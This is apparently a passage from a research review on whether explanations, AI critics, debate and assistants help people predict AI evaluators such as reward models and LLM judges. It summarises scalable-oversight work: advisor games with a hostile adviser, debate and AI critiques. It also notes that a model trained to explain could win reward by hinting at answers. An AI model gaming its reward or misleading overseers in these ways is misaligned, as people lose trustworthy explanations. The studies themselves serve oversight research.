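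It is also unclear how much the hints taught people about the posts. One AI-written post asked for help building a computer processor for a class. HD-RL's hints pointed to "carefully balanced disclaimers" and "emotionally calibrated appeals", while the version trained on the LLM judge's preferences pointed to "emotional authenticity and personal vulnerability". A reader could guess the intended answer from the adjectives without looking at the post. In the first round, people recognised 65.3% of AI posts when the hints used words associated with AI and 37.3% when they used words associated with people.

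A model that can tell who wrote a post could therefore raise its readers' accuracy just by choosing words that hint at the answer. Goldman and Kearns ruled out such coded hints in their theory of teaching, but HD-RL's reward does not. Researchers could find out what people learned by testing the same people on new posts without the hints.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) had already used this design with image classifiers. People studied images alongside the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for new images. While studying, but not during the test, some also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. About 240 people passed the screening for each of three tasks.

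People first had to predict the answers of a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the background, such as snow or grass. It got half the images wrong, so being able to tell the animals apart didn't help. After three rounds of study, people who had seen no heatmaps predicted 62.9% of its answers correctly, while those who had seen the best of six types of heatmap predicted 84.1%. People who had seen heatmaps unrelated to the classifier predicted 61.4%, so the benefit didn't come from paying closer attention to a coloured image.

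Heatmaps also helped people predict how a classifier would sort leaves, raising their accuracy from 78.6% to as much as 86.3%. But none of the six types of heatmap significantly helped people predict when a third classifier would confuse kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for. If it highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether their width, length or colour mattered.

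The researchers also scored the heatmaps for faithfulness, by deleting the parts of the input that each heatmap marked as important and measuring how much the classifier's confidence fell. The most faithful types weren't the most useful, and the correlation between faithfulness and usefulness was, if anything, slightly negative. But the six types also differed in appearance and complexity, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of faithfulness.

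### How accurate an explanation has to be

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, isolated the effect of explanation correctness by inventing both the evaluator and its explanations. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and recruited 200 people. Each person saw curves that a simulated AI had sorted into class A or class B. A curve belonged to A if one stretch contained a peak and to B if it contained a valley. That stretch moved from curve to curve, and the rest of each curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the explanation to find the right stretch.

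The explanation was a heatmap over the curve that showed where to look without revealing the answer, since a highlighted stretch could contain either a peak or a valley. Baer and colleagues made some heatmaps less accurate by shifting the highlight sideways, so that it covered only part of the right stretch. Each person saw heatmaps of the same accuracy throughout. They made 20 practice predictions, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then 20 more without feedback.

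| Share of the highlight in the right place | People | Correct predictions | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

People were close to guessing with the two least accurate heatmaps. Reducing heatmap accuracy from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, probably because people's performance could not fall much further. The result for 85% is inconclusive, because the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 2 compared with perfect heatmaps.

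Participants' scores were split in a way that the averages don't show. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of the predictions right, while many of the others were near 50%. With heatmaps at 70% or 55%, nobody got more than 75% right. So errors in the explanations mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict well.

Even a perfect explanation was not enough for most people. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 participants across the four groups described only the highlighting, not the curve underneath. Some may never have realised that they were supposed to look at the curve. Of the 23 people who predicted well with perfect heatmaps, 12 could state the rule, nine gave a wrong one and two gave none. Some of the nine may have known more than they could put into words, while others may have had a wrong theory that happened to work, like some participants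 in the feed study.

People's sense of how well they understood the AI was a poor guide to whether they could predict it. Among people shown perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of those shown heatmaps that were 70% accurate and 37% of those shown heatmaps that were 55% accurate, although hardly anyone in those two groups could predict the AI. People's ratings of their understanding correlated weakly to moderately with how accurately they predicted the AI if they had perfect heatmaps, and mostly little or not at all if they didn't.

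These thresholds don't apply directly to RewardExplainer, whose explanations passed both checks at most 48% of the time, because the two percentages measure different things. Every heatmap in a group was wrong by the same amount, whereas someone reading RewardExplainer's output would get a mixture of sound and unsound explanations. They might learn from the sound ones, or they might be unable to tell which were which. An explanation in words can also state what to look for, which a heatmap can't.

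### More confidence, little more accuracy

Language models can explain their own answers in words. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tests whether these explanations help people. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted the model's answer to an altered version of the question. They made each prediction twice, first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it.

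Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. A gain that small could easily be due to chance or to seeing the question a second time. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The volunteers' written reasons show when explanations were useful. Some explanations stated a general criterion that also answered the altered question. One mentioned programmes that provide free or cheaper school lunches to eligible pupils, and a volunteer used this to predict GPT-4's answer about who is guaranteed lunch. Other explanations didn't cover the condition that had changed. A few were convincing but irrelevant, and led people to abandon correct predictions. One volunteer noticed that an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

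The same study also tested language models as readers, and they appeared to benefit far more than people did. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average and a stronger model's by about 15. Some of the gap between models and people probably comes from the scoring. People always had to guess, but the models could decline to predict, which seems to have counted as a miss, so an explanation could raise their score just by making them willing to answer.

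The models' predictions were also poor substitutes for individual human predictions. They matched on about 60% of the questions that people answered, both with and without explanations. Random yes-or-no answers would match about half the time. A developer who chose explanations by how much they helped a model could therefore end up with ones that do little for people.

### Explanations that judges liked

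*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* shows the same problem with LLM judges. Ai and colleagues wanted to teach people how to choose the most informative test, the skill an applicant needs to find out what an evaluator requires. Participants saw an electrical circuit with one faulty component and chose where to connect extra power. If the bulb came on, the fault was before that point. Otherwise, it was somewhere else. The best test divides the suspect components as evenly as possible, as in the halving searches from the theory section.

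The score for a test was the information it was expected to provide:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here p is the share of suspects in the smaller group. With eight suspects, a test that divides them four and four provides 1 bit, while a test that separates one suspect from the other seven provides 0.54 bits. Ai and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the best available test always scored 1 and a useless one scored 0.

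A program first learned the strategy as a set of logical rules. Two coding language models described what the rules did, and a third model combined their descriptions into an explanation. Three LLM judges scored the results, and the researchers chose from the top quarter after checking for mistakes. The judges rated explanations from this pipeline above those a model wrote without help from the coding models, and above the templates used to teach people in earlier experiments with logic programs. They marked the templates down for lacking context and depth.

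The checking was necessary because the judges gave 8, 6 and 9 out of 10 to an explanation that contained an error. It told people to count the components before and after each test point, which gives the wrong groups when a circuit has branches.

All participants practised on circuits and got feedback on their answers. Then they solved 15 problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The analysis covers 144 people.

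| What people had besides practice | People | Result compared with practice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | – |
| Explanations from the pipeline | 62 | No advantage |
| Short explanations by experts | 42 | No overall advantage, but stronger learners did better (d = 1.08) |

The d in the table is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A d of 1.08 is a large effect. Among the people who had done well at the start, those with the experts' text also did better than those with the pipeline's text (d = 0.97). These comparisons were exploratory, so a new experiment would have to confirm them. An earlier version of the study, with 83 people, also found no significant advantage for the pipeline's explanations. But both groups did much better than random choice, so practice alone had already taught people a good deal.

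The pipeline's explanation of how to choose a test is more than 300 words long. It introduces a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder", and gives five steps for using them. The experts explained the same choice in 38 words, ending with the instruction to choose the test "for which the smaller group is largest". Ai and colleagues think that understanding the long version took more effort than solving the problem. That would fit the cognitive window from the earlier game experiments, but the study didn't vary length separately from the other differences between the texts.

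### Charts, rules and sentences

A chart or a list of rules might help people who gain little from a long text. *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) compared all three formats using an imaginary egg cooker. The cooker had six settings, including the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude. An AI system recommended values that were slightly off, and participants had five attempts to correct them and produce a perfect soft-boiled egg. After each attempt, they learned whether the egg was undercooked or overcooked, and roughly by how much.

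Everyone first cooked three eggs with only the recommended values, then three more with an explanation of which settings to adjust. One group read explanations that GPT-4 wrote. They might read, for example, that they should leave the altitude alone and set the mass between 70 and 74 grams. GPT-4 worked from the same information that a second group saw as rules and a third saw as a bar chart. Each group had 71 people.

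People succeeded at 54% of the tasks with explanations and 29% without them. The formats didn't differ significantly, either in success or in how well people thought they understood the machine. But success rates varied so much from person to person that a true difference of 10 percentage points between two formats could easily have gone undetected with groups of this size. The eggs with explanations always came last, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

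For someone facing an evaluator, this advice is like a letter that says which parts of an application to change and by how much. It was accurate and participants could act on it immediately, which may be why it helped so much more than GPT-4's accounts of its own answers. But they could follow it without learning how the cooker worked. In 55.7% of the successful cases, participants tried only values within the recommended ranges. Average agreement with "I was able to understand how the egg cooking machine works" rose from 3.12 to 3.70 out of 5, but participants did not have to predict how an egg would turn out.

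### What each training target would produce

Explanations can be faithful, appealing or instructive, and a model trained to write explanations with one of these qualities won't necessarily write ones with the others. Suppose the funder from the first section, which weights clarity at 0.5, evidence at 0.3 and length at 0.2, trains a model to write its rejection letters. One letter goes to the applicant who scored 0.58 and needed 0.6.

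If the funder rewards faithfulness as RewardExplainer does, a letter earns credit when adding the feature it names raises the score. "Be clearer", "add evidence" and "write more" are all true and would all earn credit, but none of them shows how much each criterion counts or that the application fell short by only 0.02. This reward does not train the model to prefer the letter from which an applicant would learn most.

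The circuit study suggests that if the funder instead rewarded whichever letter an LLM judge prefers, the letters would become longer and more detailed without teaching applicants more. Asking people which letter they prefer might not solve the problem. Shu and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which users gave the worst ratings to the most helpful form of decision support.

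HD-RL's reward would favour letters that lead to good decisions, as judged by some standard outside the evaluator. If that standard is the real quality of an application, the model would learn to recommend better evidence and never mention padding. The funder and applicants who want to improve their work might be happy with this. But an applicant who relied on such letters wouldn't expect padded applications to pass, even though some of them would. People would learn less about the evaluator's mistakes from letters that were better at steering them towards quality.

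A reward for predicting the evaluator's verdicts on other applications would expose those mistakes, but it could encourage false but convenient explanations. For example, the model might write that clarity counts twice as much as evidence and twice as much as length. This rule is easy to remember, but it implies weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which are wrong. It can mislead people only about applications within 0.05 of the pass mark, and the rejected application is one of these. The rule gives it 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.60, so an applicant who believed the letter would think the funder had made a mistake.

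A developer could adapt HD-RL to train a model to write explanations that help people predict an evaluator's verdicts. This would take two changes. First, readers would predict the evaluator's verdict instead of the true answer. Second, they would predict it for a different application from the one in the letter. Without the second change, the model could be rewarded for hinting at the verdict, as it could for hinting at the author of a post. The simulator would also need predictions from real people, since the version built on a language model's decisions did much worse. Collecting the human decisions for HD-RL took four months.

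No one appears to have tried this. The developer could also use RewardExplainer's edits to discard unfaithful letters before rewarding the rest. That would remove the first section's letter about a lack of novelty but would miss the false claim about clarity, because the edits test only whether a change raises or lowers the score.

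## Experiments with AI assistants between the evaluator and the person

People facing an evaluator can ask an AI assistant, such as a chatbot, for help instead of relying on the evaluator's operator for an explanation. The assistant can describe how the evaluator behaves, choose cases that would teach the person its standard, point out flaws in an explanation, or predict the verdict. With the first three kinds of help, an applicant still has to work out what the funder will decide, but a prediction removes that work, and the applicant may learn nothing about the funder's model.

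### Describing behaviour from the outside

An assistant can describe an evaluator without seeing inside it, if it has enough examples of what the evaluator does. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method for software agents. A program records the situations an agent encounters and the actions it takes, then fits a decision tree to them. Each path through the tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a predicted action. To explain an action, the program lists the questions and answers on the path to it, and a language model turns the list into a short explanation.

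The agents searched a grid of 20 rooms for disaster victims. Some cleared rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first. GPT-4 tended to assume that agents cleared rubble immediately. Some moves by the exploring agents fitted both strategies. For these moves, GPT-4 named the right strategy 90% of the time when it had the tree's questions, but never when it had only examples of the agent's behaviour. An assistant that describes an evaluator could make the same mistake, reporting what a sensible evaluator would reward instead of what the evaluator actually rewards.

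Twenty-nine people predicted an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. The tree-based explanations clearly helped, but how much is uncertain. Compared with no explanation, they multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by 4 according to the paper's main text, and by 14 according to its appendix. Someone who would otherwise be right half the time would be right 80% of the time under the first figure and 93% under the second. People also predicted better with these explanations than with ones GPT-4 wrote from examples alone, and their results did not differ significantly from those with a human expert's explanations.

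However, participants couldn't tell which explanations contained invented facts. Some even liked explanations they knew didn't fit the agent's strategy, because those explanations could be true of a different agent.

A decision tree needs a structured list of facts about each case, which an essay doesn't provide. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) tried a related approach on two real evaluators, LLM judges that decide whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. For each verdict, a language model proposes concepts that count for and against it. Another tool estimates which words influenced the judge, and the system drops any concept that those words don't support. In one case, a judge wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. The explanation listed "cutting off heads" and "distressing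 imagery" as reasons for the verdict, and the cooking context as a reason against it. The system then merges similar concepts from many verdicts into a set of general rules.

When the rules were applied automatically, they matched the judges' verdicts on 57% to 98% of requests, depending on the judge and the dataset. To test whether the rules helped people, eighteen of the researchers' colleagues read either these rules or an older method's rules about single words, then predicted a judge's verdicts on ten requests. Those with the new rules were right only 60% of the time and those with the old ones 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants still rated the new rules as more useful (p = 0.04).

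Neither group made predictions without rules, so the study can't show whether either set helped. On this dataset, the rules matched one judge on only 74% of requests and the other on 60%, so even someone who applied them perfectly would have made many mistakes. Gajcin and colleagues add that participants struggled to understand the rules. Outside descriptions have helped people predict simple agents, but the one small test on evaluators found no clear benefit.

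### Choosing cases to learn from

An assistant could instead pick a few informative cases. Goldman and Kearns's work on the teaching dimension shows that these can sometimes replace a very large number of random ones. Experiments so far have tested only similar approaches.

In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an AI system labelled the practice cases but didn't choose them. Some novices practised diagnosing cancer on scans that showed each nodule's location and the AI's estimate of the probability that it was malignant, without giving reasons. When they later diagnosed new scans without help, they were more accurate than novices who had practised without AI. The benefit was larger in another study where the AI also pointed out diagnostic features. People can therefore learn from a model's outputs alone, but the study tested whether they could diagnose cancer, not whether they could predict the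 AI's answers when it was wrong.

EvalGen does choose cases, but for people who are building an evaluator. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a tool to help developers check a language model's outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria and writes several checks for each, either as code or as instructions for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the tool picks outputs for the developer to grade as good or bad. For each criterion, it then keeps the check that agrees best with those grades.

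Nine practitioners used EvalGen to evaluate a system that extracted well-known names from tweets, and their standards changed as they graded. Two of them at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they decided that most of the items being proper nouns was enough. Another had a rule against hashtags, but became unsure what it meant after noticing that some outputs changed "#Nike" to "Nike". Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" to describe how people work out the criteria they need for grading by grading outputs.

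One participant twice gave an output a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades. When asked whether the final checks matched their grades, participants gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 7.

Criteria drift limits what any assistant can explain. If a person's early grades follow a stricter rule than their later ones, an evaluator trained on all of them may learn a mixture of the two rules. Neither rule would then predict the evaluator's verdicts well.

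The same wording can also hide different requirements. Two participants who wanted no hashtags got the same check, which searched for the hashtag symbol. This suited the one who wanted "Nike" without the symbol, but not the one who wanted the system to ignore hashtags altogether. An applicant who read the criterion "no hashtags" would have to guess which requirement it meant.

Human involvement still improved the checks in one of the researchers' two tests. For product descriptions, four checks based on criteria a person had approved caught 73% of the bad outputs, while a fully automatic system used nine checks and caught 49%. Both sets of checks wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs. For summaries of medical calls, both sets caught only a third of the bad outputs.

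### Two advisers, one of them hostile

Assistants can also criticise each other's explanations. In *Advisor games*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano turned this idea into a test of whether a decision is understandable. Someone who understands why a decision is good should be able to tell it from a bad one by studying explanations of both, without trying them out.

In the game, two advisers each propose a decision to a human judge. One wants the judge to do well and the other badly, but the judge doesn't know which is which. The judge can question both and must then choose one of the decisions. A system passes if the judge does well no matter what the hostile adviser does. For example, an image recognition system would be understandable if it could convince a blind person that its answers were right.

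The same game could test whether an applicant understands a funder's model. Suppose the hostile adviser says the application from the first section will pass because its three scores average 0.6, the pass mark. The friendly adviser replies that the criteria don't count equally, and points to an application that passed with a lower average. An applicant who sees why this reply is decisive has learned something about the model.

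Christiano found a serious flaw in the game. If the judge already trusts some algorithm, the friendly adviser can run it, and the judge only has to work out which adviser ran it correctly. When the advisers disagree about the final result, the judge asks each for their result halfway through the calculation. If those match, the mistake is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Repeating this about 20 times narrows a million-step calculation to a single step, which the judge can check by hand.

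An applicant could use this procedure to confirm a reward model's score by checking a single multiplication and still not know what the model rewards. With this procedure, the judge still has to trust the algorithm, but not the adviser.

Christiano suggested several remedies but considered none of them very satisfactory. The rules could limit how much of the training data the advisers can store, keep the judge from knowing anything about the algorithm, or require a simple way of judging that would work for many tasks. Researchers could also inspect each solution to see whether it depends on trust.

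A person also can't judge every decision, so in another version of the game, a simple program first lets the advisers settle their dispute and calls the person only if they fail. The program tracks which adviser has given bad advice before.

The game assumes that people can recognise good explanations even when someone is trying to mislead them. A companion essay, Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control*, proposes testing this with human experts who have no interest in the truth and a layperson whose only role is to decide what to reward them for. Researchers have since run similar experiments with language models in place of the experts.

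### Critiques and debates

People looked for flaws in summaries in an early experiment with AI critics (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to spot. People found it 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they saw eight critiques written by a model. About the same share of their criticisms was valid with help (71%) as without it (73%), so they didn't simply accept whatever the model wrote.

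The models seemed able to detect some flaws that they didn't describe, so an explanation may be flawed even when a critic reports nothing wrong. Rejection letters would be harder to critique than summaries. A critic can check a summary against the original text, but a letter that falsely gives lack of novelty as the reason for rejection may contain nothing suspicious. To detect the false reason, the critic would need to test the evaluator or have a record of its past verdicts.

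In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that early results depended on what the debaters could see. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer questions about a passage. In 2023, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. A 2024 study without hidden texts used a weaker language model as the judge, and found that debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

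Two more recent experiments compared debate with a single adviser who argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong.

| Questions | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about COVID-19 (2025) | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Claims about COVID-19 (2025) | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Little-known science and technology (2026) | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Little-known science and technology (2026) | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

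The COVID-19 results come from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), a study of 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on the disease. When a single adviser contradicted the judge, judges who were wrong ended up with the right answer 75% of the time if the adviser was right, but judges who were right kept their answer only 49% of the time if the adviser was wrong. So people could partly tell good advice from bad, but they were still often misled. An applicant whose assistant misdescribes the evaluator may be just as easy to mislead.

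Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people, using Claude Opus 4.5 for the debaters. The gain in accuracy from debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). But people in the debate group started below 50%, so even random answers afterwards would have raised their accuracy, and their accuracy after the debate, 57.6%, isn't far above chance.

In a separate experiment, people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. This is closer to a test of understanding, because the debate didn't address that question directly. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the questions they answered before the debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the result was not significant, and the 95% confidence interval of 49% to 67% includes chance.

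Combining several people's votes after a debate, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate added no significant gain.

Language models were less consistent judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. An applicant therefore couldn't safely rely on just any model to do the judging.

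In all these debates, the right answer was a fact about the world. A debate about what an evaluator will decide would have the advantage that submitting the work reveals who was right.

### Taking the assistant away

If an assistant rewrites an application until it passes, the applicant may understand the evaluator no better than before. Researchers can find out what people have learned by later testing them without the assistant. Most studies that do this involve ordinary tasks, not evaluators.

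| Task | With the assistant | Alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | Solved more problems than the control group | Solved 57%, against 74% for the control group |
| Fractions, second experiment | Solved more problems than the control group | Solved 71%, against 77% for the control group |
| High-school mathematics | 48% better in practice | 17% worse in the exam |
| Board game | Held 27.3 discs at the end, against 21.5 | No reliable advantage |

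*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the fraction experiments. In the first, people worked on 12 problems with or without GPT-5, which had the solutions. The assistant was then removed without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. People who had used it skipped 20% of these, compared with 11% for those who hadn't.

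The first experiment probably exaggerated the loss. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the assistant could pass that screen by copying its answers. In the second experiment, the researchers instead screened people on a pre-test that everyone took without help. The loss shrank to 6 percentage points but was still significant (p = 0.019), while the difference in skipping was not.

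How people used the assistant may matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the assistant. These groups had similar pre-test scores, but people chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them could explain the result.

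In the high-school study, Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,000 students to practise with or without GPT-4, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). Liu and colleagues report that a version of the assistant designed as a tutor did less harm. The board-game result comes from *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), which compared 111 people with an assistant to 100 without one. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Those who asked may have been weaker to begin with, but their scores with the assistant overstated how well they did without it.

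Assistance doesn't always leave people worse off. The novices who practised on labelled scans did better alone than those who had practised without AI. In Bai and colleagues' iRULER study, which comes closest to the case of an evaluator, students who had received the most detailed feedback improved most at revising alone, though every group had received some feedback. The results may be mixed because people learn when the assistant gives them something to work with rather than doing the work for them.

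These studies tested whether people could do a task, not whether they could predict an evaluator. The studies of HD-RL's hints didn't withdraw the help. Cabitza and Vicente came closer by giving 289 medical students a simulated diagnostic task with a hidden criterion. Some students received an AI's advice, some also saw how confident it was, and others learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. The researchers concluded that the kind of support affected what students learned.

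*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), which reanalysed the data, points out that the right answer to every case that depended on the hidden criterion was "positive", so students who had only become more inclined to say "positive" would also have scored well. A test of whether people understand an evaluator should therefore include both cases that the evaluator accepts and cases that it rejects.

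### When a reliable prediction is enough

An applicant could reply that they want the grant and don't care about the funder's model. If an assistant predicts verdicts reliably and stays available, the applicant can revise the application until the assistant predicts success. Zhang and colleagues defend their explanations of rescue agents on similar grounds. An explanation may not match how the agent decides, but it only has to be "faithful enough to be *useful*". People plan around each other's behaviour with only a rough idea of what others are thinking.

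This is a good reply when someone can check the assistant's record, which they can do without understanding the evaluator by comparing the assistant's predictions with the evaluator's verdicts. An assistant that is right 95% of the time has a 60% chance of getting all of ten predictions right, while one that is right 80% of the time has an 11% chance. A school that submits thousands of essays could check an assistant thoroughly, but someone applying for one loan would have to rely on other people's records, which might come from different kinds of cases or from before the lender changed its model.

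An assistant can also do well on average but fail near the pass mark, or on cases where the evaluator differs from human judgement. Applicants who don't themselves understand what the evaluator requires are unlikely to notice these errors.

The operator could avoid unreliable predictions by letting the assistant run the evaluator on each draft. But an assistant with unlimited runs could also learn how much padding raises a score, so the operator might want to restrict access.

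Even perfect predictions wouldn't give a rejected applicant the reasons needed to contest a decision. An assistant that perfectly predicted a biased evaluator's decisions would also reproduce the bias without drawing attention to it.

An assistant could give applicants practice by having them guess the verdict before it shows its own prediction. Their guesses would show whether they were coming to understand the evaluator. None of the experiments here tried this.

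## Field evidence from evaluators that affect people's money, posts and grades

People can ignore an evaluator they face in everyday life, and responding to it takes time or money. In Kenya, many lenders score borrowers by how they use their phones, and 27% of adults had such a loan outstanding in 2018. Some borrowers have learned what the lenders' models reward. One fraudster studied a lender's approvals for several months using 30 SIM cards, each with its own record, and then took $30,000 in a day. Most borrowers have far fewer chances to experiment. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested how ordinary phone users respond to such a model, with and without seeing its rule.

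### Paid to look like a high earner

The researchers built an app that imitated a digital lender, and 1,557 people in Nairobi took part. Financial regulations ruled out real loans, so the app offered weekly payments instead. It recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, such as calls, texts and battery charging. In one challenge, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed from their phone use that they had a high income.

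The app made its estimates with a weighted sum, fitted to weeks in which nobody had a reason to change their behaviour. The ordinary rule for income started at about $3, added 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 cents for each text received, and subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent. Some participants, chosen at random, saw the rule in words and could move sliders to see what they would earn. The others learned only what the app was estimating and how much they could win. Everyone had to accept the week's challenge before seeing it, so the rule couldn't affect who accepted.

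To make the rules readable, the researchers limited each one to three features. People in focus groups had trouble with decimals, so the app offered "3 shillings for every 10 texts" instead of 0.3 shillings per text.

The table shows how participants' weekly phone use changed during the income challenge, with standard errors in brackets.

| Behaviour | What the rule rewarded | Change with rule hidden | Change with rule revealed |
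|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | More | −4.7 (8.3) | +13.7 (12.9) |
| Texts sent | Fewer | +12.5 (13.4) | −17.5 (11.0) |
| Texts received | More | +17.4 (22.1) | −6.5 (18.8) |

People who couldn't see the rule made fewer calls and sent more texts, both of which lowered their pay, while those who could see it made more calls and sent fewer texts. None of these changes is statistically significant, and the effect of the revealed rule on calls could plausibly be anything from 12 fewer to 39 more. Even with the rule revealed, the number of texts people received moved in the direction that lowers pay, perhaps because people who send fewer texts get fewer replies.

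The other challenges showed the same pattern. Some rewarded people for using their phones like someone who was married or who had advanced technical skills. Across all of them, 38.5% of the estimated changes were in the rewarded direction when the rule was hidden, compared with 75.4% when it was revealed. With the rule hidden, 21.1% of the changes were statistically significant in the wrong direction and 14.0% in the rewarded direction.

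So people who had to guess did no better than chance, and possibly worse. They may have assumed that richer people use their phones more for everything, much as people in the feed study assumed that every algorithm rewards engagement. But the same participants contributed to several of these estimates, so the 38.5% is weak evidence that they shared a wrong theory.

The experiment comes close to a test of counterfactual simulation, because people who change their behaviour to earn more must have some belief about how the payment will change. But they must also think the change is worth making, and sending ten fewer texts earned only about 4 cents, so a participant who understood the rule might have ignored it. Another might have moved the sliders until the payment rose and remembered nothing afterwards. The researchers never asked participants to predict a payment without the sliders, so the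 results show that people can use a rule but don't establish how well they understood it.

### A rule designed for people who respond

The researchers also designed a second set of rules to withstand gaming. This required knowing how easily people can change each behaviour, so in earlier weeks they had paid participants for one behaviour at a time, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. They assumed that the cost of a change rises with its square:

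$$\text{cost} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, c\, (x - x_0)^2$$

Here x₀ is how often a person would normally do something in a week, x is how often they choose to do it, and c is how hard it is to change. If the rule pays β each time, a person earns the most after costs by stopping when one more action would cost as much as it pays:

$$x - x_0 = \frac{\beta}{c}$$

The estimate of c was 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made. The ordinary income rule should therefore lead a typical person to send about 11 fewer texts (0.395 / 0.035) but make only 1.3 more calls (0.625 / 0.48). Such figures are hard to guess. When the researchers asked 171 outsiders how Kenyans would respond to payments, the values of c implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured values.

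If everyone made the same change, the operator could correct for it by adjusting the fixed part of the payment, but some people can change their behaviour more easily than others. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability finds it twice as easy as someone at the 10th, so two people with the same income can end up with different scores. The robust rule therefore gives less weight to behaviours that are easy to change. For income, it cut the deduction for each text sent from 0.395 to 0.107 cents, replaced texts received with evening texts, and kept most of the payment for calls.

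The researchers measured error as the typical gap between what the app paid someone and what it would have paid if it had known their true income or other characteristic. These are the results for all the challenges together:

| Rule | Expected error if nobody responds | Error with rule hidden | Error with rule revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.66 | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.74 | $3.71 | $4.13 |

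Revealing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. If an operator used the robust rule and revealed it instead, the error would be only 9.3% higher than with the ordinary rule hidden. The robust rule's advantage when both were revealed is statistically significant for all the challenges combined (p = 0.021) but not for income alone (p = 0.495).

An earlier draft, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reported errors of $4.00 for the ordinary rule when hidden, $4.93 for the same rule when revealed, and $4.31 for the robust rule when revealed. It covered three characteristics, while the current figures cover eight and include nearly six times as many weeks of hidden-rule data. Revealing the ordinary rule raised its error by the same percentage in both versions.

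That cost is less certain than the agreement suggests. Some participants had already been paid for changing the same behaviours in earlier weeks, which might have taught them how. Björkegren and colleagues report the errors without these people in an appendix dated August 2026. The ordinary rule's error was then $5.12 when hidden and $4.68 when revealed, so disclosure appeared to improve accuracy, but the first figure has a standard error of $0.45, so this could easily be chance. When both rules were revealed, the robust rule still had a smaller error than the ordinary one ($4.11 against $4.68), so its advantage is the more dependable result. But the researchers chose the characteristics partly because the two rules differed enough to compare, so the advantage might be smaller elsewhere.

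The main results also conflict with the price of opacity from the theory section, since both rules were more accurate when hidden. One reason may be that payments rose gradually, so there was no pass mark for people to misjudge. People who couldn't see the rule apparently changed their behavior too little to affect its accuracy much. The app also had little accuracy to lose, because phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income even when nobody was trying to look rich.

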